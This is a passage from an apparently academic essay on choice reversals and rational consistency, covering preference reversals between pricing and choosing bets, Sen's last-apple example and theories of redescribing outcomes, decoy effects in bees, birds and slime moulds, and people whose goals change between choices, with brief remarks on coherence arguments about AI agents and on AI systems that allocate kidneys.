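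The tasks also differ in that people usually see both bets when they choose but only one when they name a price. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants said his assessment changed when he priced a bet because he had nothing to compare it with. But in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people also saw a single bet when they chose between it and cash, and those choices implied much lower values than their prices did. The presence of the other bet cannot explain that difference.

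Sellers in ordinary life also have good reason to ask for more than they would accept, and participants may bring this habit into the laboratory. People reverse less often with buying prices, which suggests that the habit plays some part. However, most people still reversed when Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of buying or selling. Participants instead moved a slider, which always started at zero, to the point where they would rather have the money than the bet.

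Lichtenstein and Slovic take a more general defence from Tversky. A rough method of pricing saves effort and may do almost as well as careful calculation, as long as nobody sets out to exploit it. Whether the method is sensible then depends on how much its errors cost. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, they could cost a lot. The riskier bet paid £12.50 on average. Someone who dislikes risk may reasonably value it at £6.55, and someone who enjoys risk at £18.32. But no single attitude to risk supports both figures, and a person whose choices express her real attitude would turn down offers of up to £18 for something worth less than £7 to her.

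Loomes and Pogrebna do not say whether prices or choices show a person's true preference. Of their 184 participants, 85 priced the riskier bet at more than £12 but all eight times chose the safer one, which could pay at most £12. Either they repeatedly gave up something worth more than £12 to them for a chance of getting £12, or their prices were far too high. Regret theory cannot reconcile these prices and choices. Governments sometimes use surveys of what people would pay for safety or a cleaner environment to decide which projects to fund, so this conflict could lead them to fund projects that the same people would reject in a direct choice.

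Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 11 of the students who had played for real money to defend their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. The interviewers pressed harder the longer a student resisted, so the nine who changed an answer may have been responding to pressure as much as to the argument. One student admitted that he used one model for choosing and another for pricing, and that neither was really accurate, but he thought them sound enough for betting and saw no need to change them.

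## The last apple: when the menu changes what an option is

A bet is the same whether people choose it or price it, so it is hard to excuse a reversal between the two. Other apparent reversals may not be reversals, because what looked like one option was really two. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). When a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest, it has one apple left. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

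- From {nothing, apple 1}, she chooses nothing.
- From {nothing, apple 1, apple 2}, she chooses apple 1.

She violates menu independence, because she takes apple 1 from the longer menu but not from the shorter one. She also violates regularity, because adding apple 2 raises the probability that she takes apple 1 from zero to one. No utility function over these three options fits both choices, since her choice from the shorter menu requires taking nothing to score higher than taking apple 1, and her choice from the longer menu requires the reverse. Her choices have the same formal pattern as those of the shopper who switches shredders when a decoy appears.

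But this way of listing her options leaves out something she cares about, which is whether anyone else can still have an apple. The list can include it:

| Basket | Her options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | Take nothing, or take the last apple | Take nothing |
| Two apples | Take nothing, or take an apple and leave one | Take an apple and leave one |

The second menu does not include "take the last apple", so the first menu is no longer a subset of the second, and menu independence does not apply to the two choices. Both choices fit a utility of 2 for taking an apple and leaving one, 1 for taking nothing and 0 for taking the last apple.

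The guest differs from the diner who ordered steak once he heard about the frog legs. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the diner's aim, a good steak, can be stated without mentioning the menu, which he uses only to judge how likely he is to get one. The guest's rule about last apples has to mention what else is in the basket, and she would follow it even if she knew everything about the fruit.

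### Sen's conclusion and the replies

Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". The guest's two choices look contradictory to an observer who sees only the letters x, y and z, but not to one who also knows about her manners.

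Many theorists accept the example but think the standard theory can explain it. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of a menu and an option that must not be chosen from it. The guest's norm forbids only one choice, taking apple 1 when the only other option is to take nothing. She picks the best option the norm allows, so one fixed ranking, with apples above nothing, explains both choices. Bossert and Suzumura work out exactly which patterns of choice such a ranking can explain for a given norm.

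Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. A guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though she would leave the last pear. In Bossert and Suzumura's model, she never takes a forbidden fruit, however much she wants it. The model also places almost no restriction on what a norm may forbid. A norm that forbade everything except what a person chose would fit any behaviour, so we need evidence of the norm other than the choices it explains.

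Even a well-known norm is easy to state wrongly. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner modelled politeness as never taking the single best item, which works for slices of cake. Bossert and Suzumura later gave the counterexample of a basket with one apple and one orange. Politeness doesn't require a guest who prefers apples to take the orange, because the others at the table may prefer oranges.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a more general method. If taking an option from one menu differs from taking it from another in ways that matter to the person, the theorist treats the two acts as different options. This removes the guest's inconsistency without assuming that she always obeys the norm. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the method supports Sen, because a theorist who did not know about her manners would have no reason to separate the two ways of taking an apple.

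The same difficulty affects experiments. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that when someone's choices violate menu independence, this shows only that at least one of two hypotheses is false: that the experimenter has described the options as the person sees them, or that the person chooses consistently among the options as described. For the shredder shopper, the experimenter has assumed that she cares about price and capacity and not about which other machines are in the shop. An observer can conclude only that her choices are incoherent if that is a correct and complete description of what she cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also reject the opposite dogma, that every apparent inconsistency must reflect some further concern.

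### When any behaviour fits

A theorist can always invent a further concern. Suppose the theorist makes the whole menu part of every option, so that the shopper's options become "A, bought when A and B were on sale", "A, bought when A, B and C were on sale", and so on. Each option now occurs on only one menu, so no choice from one menu can conflict with a choice from another. If the theorist then gives a score of 1 to whatever the shopper bought on each occasion and 0 to everything else, every choice she made maximises utility. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that violating the consistency conditions is then logically impossible, which makes the conditions uninteresting.

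Philosophers call this kind of redescription reindividuation. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises attempts to use it to defend the requirements of rationality, including transitivity, against counterexamples. If every counterexample to a requirement can be redescribed in this way, the requirement no longer rules out any choices.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently capable agents will appear coherent. Richard Ngo sets out and extends Shah's argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If outcomes are complete histories of the universe, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it in fact does, and 0 to all others. The agent maximises this function whatever it does.

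Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are cities, the agent has spent $150 to end up where it started, and its preferences look cyclic. But if outcomes are whole histories, it may value histories in which it travels in a circle. No theorem requires utility to be assigned to momentary states instead of histories, and Ngo knows of no compelling argument that capable agents will care only about states.

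Restricting outcomes to momentary states would also rule out sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. It may be impossible to tell from the state of the world at any single moment whether she succeeded, because the records may be lost or forged. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

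The restriction may not even exclude the circular trip. When the agent gets back to San Francisco, it is slightly older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, so it has not returned to exactly the same state. People usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most observers would call her inconsistent, although only the second ice cream comes with the memory of having refused one. Ngo points out that the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory. The claim that capable agents will appear coherent is therefore substantial only if it specifies which features of outcomes count, and Ngo thinks the standard coherence arguments then no longer support it. He later said he had lost confidence in his two definitions of coherent behaviour, though not in the broad argument.

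The argument is strongest against inferring coherence from behaviour alone. Ngo himself notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one time, including preferences between lotteries it will never face. An agent that preferred one history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first would violate transitivity however finely the histories were described. Its actions might never reveal this, because it lives through only one history.

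The philosopher Brian Kim raises a further obstacle for human beings in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*. He argues that nobody can grasp a completely described outcome, so nobody can have preferences among such outcomes that ought to be coherent. He compares demanding coherence here to asking people to rank alarms that only dogs can hear and then insisting that the ranking be transitive. He concludes that the basic demand for coherence applies within a particular decision and relative to a goal. If he is right, a function over whole histories can describe what a person does but can't be a standard for her to meet.

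### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Redescription needs a limit that lets the guest treat her two apples as different outcomes without letting people treat any two outcomes as different. In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them. Leaving somebody else without fruit would count as such a difference, but the colour of the tablecloth normally would not.

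The rule conflicts with the view, held by followers of David Hume, that no single preference is irrational, however strange. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because a person accused of an irrational combination can always split an outcome in two and claim to prefer one version to the other. To block this move, the moderate Humean has to rule out that preference, which means judging a single preference after all. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends moderate Humeans by arguing that, in decision theory, the description of a problem is already supposed to capture everything relevant. This protects the axioms from the charge that they are empty, but only by leaving someone else to decide which descriptions are legitimate.

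Gustafsson adopts a rule close to Broome's, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He tests it on a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The traveller can explain the apparent cycle by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. The relevant difference is then cowardice rather than the list of alternatives, so we can ask how he ranks mountaineering against staying at home without being a coward. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences do form a cycle.

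This answers the worry that, if options are described finely enough, the person can never face the choice that would expose an inconsistency. A menu that includes mountaineering cannot also include "home when the only alternative is Rome". But once the traveller says his reason is to avoid cowardice, he could be given a choice that includes a quiet weekend nobody could call cowardly. A redescription can therefore be tested on new menus if it gives the person's reasons, but not if it only records the old menu.

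Gustafsson uses his rule to answer an objection to money pumps. The professor who swaps contracts with the dean could refuse the last swap because it would leave her with "the original post with less money, when I could have kept it for nothing", rather than just the original post with less money, and she might dislike that enough to stop. Gustafsson replies that by the last swap she can no longer keep the post for nothing. The lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and he thinks it irrational to care about a sunk cost for its own sake. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. His money-pump arguments therefore depend on a judgement about acceptable aims, much as Sen said any verdict of inconsistency must.

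In Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, notices only some of them, and chooses the bundle she ranks highest. Some properties belong to the option itself, like the size of a fruit. Others relate it to the menu, like being the last fruit of its kind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their theory, observes that whether a biscuit is the polite choice doesn't depend only on the biscuit itself. Dietrich and List do not try to say which aims are acceptable.

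Dietrich and List's polite guest prefers any fruit she can take politely to any she can't, and then prefers larger to smaller. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. A second, weak-willed guest does the same until someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, whose smell makes him forget his manners and take the banana. The polite guest always cares about how an option relates to the menu, whereas the menu changes which properties the weak-willed guest notices. Dietrich and List associate the first kind of context-dependence with sophisticated choice and the second with limited rationality, though they allow exceptions to both.

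The theorist has to list in advance the properties that might matter, or the account could fit any choice. The person must then treat options with the same listed properties alike, and her choices among bundles of properties must satisfy a consistency condition. If the list included "being this apple in this basket", any behaviour would meet these requirements. Dietrich and List accept that a stubborn theorist can always add another property, just as some nineteenth-century astronomers explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by positing an extra planet. They recommend keeping lists short and checking them against what people report and how they respond to particular properties.

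A good list of what the guest cares about also predicts choices that nobody has observed yet. If she prefers larger fruit but always leaves one of each kind, she will take a small pear from a basket with two small pears and one large apple. A utility function that gives 1 to her past choices and 0 to everything else doesn't predict what she will take from this basket.

### The apple, regret and the decoy

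The table shows whether the same item on two menus counts as two different outcomes under each rule. Dietrich and List themselves discuss the polite guest and the decoy effect. The other entries are applications of the rules.

| Case | Broome | Gustafsson | Dietrich and List |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last apple, or one of two | Different | Different | Different, if politeness is on the list |
| $4 after missing $12, or after missing $6 | Different, if regret is a reason | Different, if regret is painful | Different, if missed winnings are on the list |
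| Shredder B with or without the decoy on sale | The same, unless the decoy gives B some real advantage | The same, with the same exception | Different, if beating another option is on the list |

All three rules allow the guest's reversal. Taking the last apple leaves the other guests without one, and that difference can justify a preference and is not one that anybody has to be indifferent to. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs doesn't apply to her, because when she decides, her choice still determines whether an apple remains. We can test her excuse by supposing that everyone else had said they disliked apples. A guest who cared only about leaving an apple for the others should then take the last one. If she still refused, her reason would have to be something else, perhaps a wish to obey the etiquette rule for its own sake.

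Regret is a harder case. In the earlier ticket example, regret theory described someone whose choices between two bets and $4 in cash formed a cycle. Suppose she takes the cash and then draws ticket 20. If she turned down the riskier bet, she has missed $12, but if she turned down the safer one, she has missed only $6. If those count as different outcomes, the cash is a different option in each choice, and the cycle disappears.

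A painful feeling is a plausible reason to prefer one outcome to another, so both Broome's rule and Gustafsson's would let someone who suffers from regret distinguish the outcomes. But if she took a pill that prevented the feeling and her choices still formed a cycle, she would be responding to the missed money itself. Gustafsson's argument suggests that she should not care about that money, since after the draw she has $4 either way and cannot recover the rest. His argument may not apply here, though, because the bet was still available when she chose, whereas the professor's free option had already gone. To apply Broome's rule, we would first have to decide whether a missed gain is a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

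If the feeling counts, exploitation is also easier to avoid. A professor who would be ashamed of paying for a post she once had could refuse the last swap to avoid that shame, even if she didn't care about the sunk cost itself. Her cyclic ranking of the three contracts would then leave out the shame, which also matters to her choice.

The rules disagree most about the decoy. Shredder B has the same price and capacity whether or not the inferior shredder C stands next to it. If the shopper learned something about the market from seeing C, that changed her beliefs but not what she would take home. Under Broome's and Gustafsson's rules, the mere presence of a machine she did not want gives her no reason to value B differently, so B is still the same outcome and her reversal is still a violation. An office clerk who expects to have to defend the purchase might be an exception, because the clerk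 could tell a manager that B was cheaper and took more sheets than C.

Dietrich and List can explain the reversal without any manager. In one version, the shopper always cares how many of the other available options her choice beats outright. B beats C, while A beats nothing because it takes fewer sheets than C. Without C, neither A nor B beats anything, so she may take either. The same rule correctly predicts that Wedell's control decoy, which was worse than both main gambles, favours neither. In the other version, she counts only the advantages of this kind that she has noticed, and the presence of C makes her notice that B is better than C.

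The two versions predict the same choice from every menu, because both amount to counting the options that each product beats. Her purchases therefore can't show whether she has a stable concern with how many products an option beats or is responding to whatever the shop offers. Dietrich and List would look for other evidence, such as the reasons she gives. If she cares only about price and capacity, and agrees that beating an unwanted machine is worth nothing to her, her reversal conflicts with her own aims. This is so even though a utility function over suitably chosen properties fits her choices. The dinner guest, by contrast, can admit that the apple tastes the same from either basket and still endorse both of her choices.

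## Foraging animals: decoys and changing needs

Unlike the dinner guest who left the last apple, a bird cannot explain its choices, so biologists have to judge them against what it needs. They often start by assuming that natural selection has led animals to value foods by something useful, such as the energy gained per second. Animals with fixed values of this kind would never violate regularity, but some animals do violate it.

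### Bees, birds and a slime mould

In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) offered animals foods that differed in quantity and in how far into a tube the animal had to go to reach them. They then added a third, relatively unattractive option. Both species shifted towards whichever original option was more like the new one, which is the usual direction of the decoy effect in people. The bees changed only their relative preference. The jays also chose the similar option more often in absolute terms, which violates regularity.

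Hummingbirds shifted in the opposite direction. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) tested 16 wild male rufous hummingbirds in Canada. The artificial flowers were wells of sugar solution in a plastic plate, and a coloured ring around each well marked its type. Every bird fed from a plate with two types of flower and from a plate with three. The table shows each type's average share of the last 100 flower visits in each condition.

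| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gain (joules per second) | Share with two types | Share with three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 | 41% | 28% |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 | – | 17% |

The target had more and sweeter nectar than the decoy, while the competitor had more nectar than the decoy but it was less sweet. Bateson and colleagues therefore expected the decoy to shift preference towards the target. Instead, the competitor's share of visits to the two original flowers rose from 59% to about 66%. Its share of all visits fell, so the birds as a group did not violate regularity. Seven individual birds did, six of them by visiting the competitor more. For one of the seven, the increase was a single visit in a hundred, but four showed a statistically significant change in preference between the target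 and the competitor.

Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds attended mainly to volume, which varied much more than sweetness. The decoy is close to the target in volume, so it should take visits mainly from the target, as in the similarity effect. That could explain the change in relative shares but not the absolute increases. *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (2003) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, with results similar to those found in people.

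Decoys can change the choices of even a brainless organism, the single-celled slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which searches for food with a network of tendrils. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) had it choose between foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. When they added an even less attractive food, starved slime moulds chose the better of the original two much more often, as Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports. Explanations of the decoy effect based on regret or on guesses about a seller's motives cannot apply here. The effect is not universal, however. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, ant colonies choosing a new nest satisfy menu independence in some situations.

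### What the animal has already eaten

An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal usually has to learn about foods by eating them. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that this may change how hungry the animal is. If it trains with a generous decoy, it will be better fed than if it trains with a meagre one, and a hungrier animal may have good reason to choose differently.

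Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this with starlings that pecked coloured keys for food. Each key delivered a certain amount after a certain delay, and a 60-second pause followed every delivery.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Decoy for Large | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
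| Decoy for Quick | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Large's decoy delivers as much food as Large but takes longer, and Quick's decoy is as fast as Quick but delivers less. The two decoys look equally poor if only the delay counts. Once the pause is included, Large's decoy supplies four times as much food per minute, so birds that train with it eat more. The researchers separated the effect of the decoys from the effect of this extra food in three experiments:

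1. Ten birds chose between Large and Quick with no decoy present. They also received free food that imitated what one decoy or the other would have added to their diet. They chose Large more often when they had eaten less (p < 0.01).
2. Six birds trained with each decoy in turn, and the researchers let their food intake differ. The birds again tended to choose Large more often with the meagre decoy (p = 0.06), and this difference grew over the course of a session.
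3. Another six birds also trained with each decoy, but the researchers gave them extra food so that they ate the same total amount with either one. The difference in preference disappeared (p = 0.68).

The second group also appeared to violate regularity. These birds chose Quick more often from three options when they were well fed than from two options when they were hungrier (p = 0.049). But when the researchers compared two-option and three-option choices from the same sessions, so that hunger was equal, they found no reliable difference in either group. The birds' choices depended on what they had eaten, and apparently not on whether the decoy was available when they chose.

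The effect of hunger was also the opposite of the usual decoy effect, because training with Large's decoy made Large less popular. Equalising the birds' intake should therefore have made an ordinary decoy effect easier to see, but none appeared. The evidence is still limited, because groups of six can reveal only big effects and the researchers analysed the two groups separately instead of testing whether they differed.

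Hunger could affect choices in this way if food is worth more to a bird that has less of it. Suppose the value of a bird's reserves is their square root. A bird with 4 units can reach 9 by choosing Large or 6 by choosing Quick, so Quick leaves it with 3 − 2.45 = 0.55 less value. A bird with 20 units can reach 25 or 22, and Quick leaves it with only 0.31 less. If animals make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the hungrier bird will choose Large more consistently. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports a similar pattern in monkeys, whose food choices became more consistent when they were hungry.

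Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the same argument to earlier experiments. In one study of grey jays, some birds had collected about 62 raisins before the test and others about 25. The birds with fewer raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger helping, which makes sense if they needed the food more and so had more reason to take the risk.

A rough calculation from the table of flowers suggests that the hummingbirds' decoy also lowered their energy gain by about 5%, which could have pushed them towards the more profitable competitor. But they could drink from as many flowers as they liked on each visit to the plate, so they may have made up for the loss. *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014) compared two explanations, energy gain and the usual decoy effect, by offering two different decoys. Each bird shifted towards one option whichever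 decoy was present, but that option differed between birds. Neither explanation readily accounted for this. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger accounts for every reversal in animals.

### When foods may disappear

Choices can reverse even if the animal's needs stay the same. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal that gains food as fast as possible may violate both transitivity and menu independence. According to University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the foods available now indicate which will be available soon, and that some foods take longer to handle than others. Handling time matters because an animal busy with one food cannot take another.

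Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, illustrate the model with three foods, with time here in minutes:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 minutes | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 minutes | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 minutes | 1.8 |

A and C disappear after the first minute, whether or not the animal takes them. B stays and can be eaten repeatedly. A food that is absent at the start never appears. The animal wants as much energy as possible over 20 minutes.

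1. From A and B, it chooses B. A yields 20, while eating B four times yields 32.
2. From B and C, it chooses C. C followed by two helpings of B yields 18 + 16 = 34, while four helpings of B yield 32.
3. From A and C, it chooses A. A yields 20, while C yields 18 and leaves the animal with nothing to eat for ten minutes.
4. From A, B and C, it chooses C, because C followed by two helpings of B again yields the most.

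The first three choices form a cycle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. The last two choices violate menu independence, because the animal chooses C when B is present and A when B is absent. B affects the choice even though the animal takes C first, because the animal can spend the ten minutes left after C on B. If every food took equally long to handle, the animal could take the one with the most energy each time without delaying its next meal.

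Huneman and Martens argue that the animal's preferences are consistent once the options include what happens next. It ranks C followed by two helpings of B (34) first, then four helpings of B (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). The economist Herbert Gintis similarly objects in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that the choices only seem inconsistent because there are really more than three options. The animal resembles the diner who ordered steak after hearing about the frog legs, since both use the available options as evidence about something else they care about.

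An experiment could test this redescription by teaching an animal that B will appear later even when B is absent at first. If the redescription is right, the animal should then choose C over A. Latty suggests a similar experiment in which animals would learn to forage for foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. As Howes and colleagues point out, the model produces violations only when options may be unavailable later, so it does not explain decoy effects in a single choice between gambles.

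### Consistent choices and successful policies

The animal's policy, its rule for choosing from each menu, earns 32, 34, 20 and 34 units of energy from the four menus. An animal that ranked A, B and C and always took the highest-ranked food available would choose consistently, satisfying transitivity and menu independence, but it would earn less. If the four menus are equally common, the best such ranking puts C first, B second and A third. This ranking earns 18 units instead of 20 when only A and C are available, and every other ranking loses more.

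Each choice in this example is the best available on its menu. A policy can also succeed overall even if some of its choices lose food. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, note that natural selection depends on how much reproductive success a rule produces, and that bad decisions may be side effects of a rule that usually works.

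Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found a possible example in starlings. The birds preferred an option with a lower chance of food if it told them immediately after they chose whether food was coming. They couldn't act on this information, so they got less food as a result of their preference. In the wild such information is often useful, because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can stop the chase and look for something else. A preference that increases the food an animal gets in the wild could therefore reduce it in a laboratory, where the bird has to wait regardless.

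Maximising fitness can conflict with maximising an individual's expected number of offspring. Huneman and Martens discuss an argument for this by the philosopher Samir Okasha. In a simplified version, a safe way of foraging gives each animal five offspring a year, while a risky way gives nine or one with equal probability, so both average five. If each animal's luck is independent, a large population of either type grows about fivefold each year. But if the weather gives all the risky foragers the same luck, one good year and one bad year multiply their numbers by only 9 × 1 = 9, while the safe foragers' numbers multiply by 5 × 5 = 25 over the same two years.

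A risky forager faces the same odds whether its risk is shared with others or independent, but its strategy does worse when the risk is shared. A utility function that depends only on the individual's own outcomes and their probabilities cannot capture this difference. If all the risk is shared, using the logarithm of the number of offspring as the utility restores the form of expected utility. This does not work in general when some risks are shared and others are independent.

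### Fitness and the animal's own aims

Natural selection can favour a way of choosing even if the animal doesn't care about fitness. A hummingbird may seek nectar and avoid danger without any preference about how many descendants it has. If a choice reversal increases the bird's fitness, that could explain why the reversal evolved, but it doesn't show that the choice serves the bird's own aims. A choice that reduces fitness also need not conflict with anything the bird wants.

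Consistent choices do not reveal an animal's aim. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that worms chose between two foods as if maximising some utility function. But they were probably not maximising the amount they ate, the amount of high-quality food they ate, or their potential for growth as estimated by a simple model.

Huneman and Martens warn that evolutionary explanations also need quantitative models and evidence, because researchers can always invent an environment in which a puzzling choice would have been useful. They consider the suggestion that hummingbirds violate menu independence because their ancestors chose only between pairs of flowers, but Bateson and colleagues point out that animals often face more than two options in nature. Latty suggests instead that many animals evolved to decide whether to eat the food in front of them or keep looking,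 so a simultaneous choice in a laboratory is unusual for them.

A simpler cause may be how an animal processes information. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces worms' violations of transitivity and regularity to single sensory neurons, where one option changes the response to another. This explains how the reversals happen, but not why worms have the mechanism, which could be an adaptation or a harmless by-product of one.

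McNamara and colleagues' model shows that reversals can be optimal, but not that real animals reverse for that reason. In the hummingbird experiment, the researchers refilled every flower after a feeding visit, so no type ran out for good. Under the model, a bird that had learned this, and whose needs had not changed, would have had no reason to reverse its choice. The birds in the experiment might still have been following expectations from the wild. To support that explanation, researchers would have to measure how often real flowers run out and refill, and show that changing those odds changes the birds' choices as the model predicts.

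## People whose goals change between choices

A starling's choices changed with how much it had eaten. A person's choices can also change when her goal changes, and an experimenter can change her goal with one instruction. If she is asked to pick the gadget she would most like to own and then the one she would least like to own, her picks will reverse even though her opinion of each gadget stays the same.

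Nobody would call that irrational. It matters because researchers infer value from more than what people choose. For instance, people decide faster when all their options are attractive, and certain brain regions are more active when the chosen option is much better than the rest. In nearly all of these experiments people were trying to pick the best option, so the results could reflect either how rewarding the options were or how well they suited the task.

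Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the effect of an option's value from the effect of how well it fits the person's goal. In each of two studies, 30 people rated consumer goods one at a time and then chose from sets of four, picking the best item in one block of choices and the worst in another. When the set was more attractive overall, they were faster to pick the best item but slower to pick the worst, and the two effects were about the same size. A follow-up study in which people received one of the products gave the same result.

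Participants in the second study made their choices in a brain scanner. Activity in the regions usually linked to value tracked how much better the chosen item suited the goal than the others did, not how much more rewarding it was. But activity in the same regions also depended on how attractive the whole set was, whichever item people were looking for, and so did their ratings of how much they liked each set. Although the instruction changed what people picked, it apparently didn't change how they felt about the goods.

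Eye movements reverse in a similar way. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, had 31 hungry people choose between pairs of snacks, picking either the one they wanted to eat or the one they wanted to avoid. With two snacks these amount to the same decision, yet people looked longer at the snack they valued more when picking one to eat, and longer at the other when picking one to avoid. Another 32 people compared circles filled with dots, and looked longer at the fuller circle when asked which had more dots and at the emptier one when asked which had fewer. This supports the earlier doubt about eye-tracking with bets, that people may look more at prizes when naming a price simply because the task makes prizes relevant.

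### Fruit next week, chocolate today

Outside the laboratory, people's goals are harder to identify. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each employee chose either fruit or a less healthy snack, such as a Mars bar or crisps, to receive a week later. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again. They varied hunger by approaching people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon.

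| When choosing ahead | On the day | Chose fruit a week ahead | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the others, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

About half of the employees chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead, and more than 80% did so on the day. If people had merely wavered, fruit should have been about as popular both times.

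Changes in hunger can't explain all of the switching, unless the time of day was a poor guide to how hungry people were. People in the first and last rows were in the same state both times, and most of those who had chosen fruit still switched. Hunger clearly affected what people chose, though. People who expected to be hungry chose fruit less often, and so did people who were hungry when they chose ahead, even if they would be full by the time they ate. This suggests that they misjudged what they would want.

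Read and van Leeuwen had predicted the switch using a model in which people give extra weight to immediate outcomes. In their example, a healthy snack gives 25 units of benefit immediately and 200 later, while an unhealthy one gives 100 immediately and 100 later. Suppose later benefits count for half.

- On the day, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150.
- A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the healthy snack is worth half of 225, or 112.5, and the unhealthy one half of 200, or 100.

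The benefits are the same in both calculations, but the choice reverses because some of them have become immediate. The model is consistent with two explanations of the employees' choices. A person's goal may change, so that at half past four she wants a treat more than she wants to eat well. Or she may still think it would be better to eat well but fail to do it.

Read and van Leeuwen favour the second explanation. They compare the employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers can feel how strong the craving is, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they don't demand from themselves now. The comparison is plausible for people who were equally hungry both times and so could have known what they would want. However, the experiment recorded only what people took, not whether they thought they should have taken the fruit.

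### The same moral question, asked again

People also change their answers when no treat is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children and their criminal record. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

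On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Someone flipping a coin would depart from theirs a little over a third of the time. Departures were more common when each patient was better than the other in several respects, as one would expect if people were unsure.

Some of the change seems to have been more than random error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model of each person's choices to each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Random errors that were equally common in every session would have made the models differ by the same amount whatever the gap. But a lasting change need not be an improvement in moral judgement. Some people came to use fewer of the patients' features, and they may have worked out what mattered or just been tired of the task.

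Keswani and colleagues raise this problem for AI systems that help allocate kidneys. Designers who want such a system to follow people's values must decide which answers it should follow. Keswani and colleagues think it should track considered changes of view and ignore lapses of attention, but it is often impossible to tell the two apart from choices alone.

### Goals that the setting brings to mind

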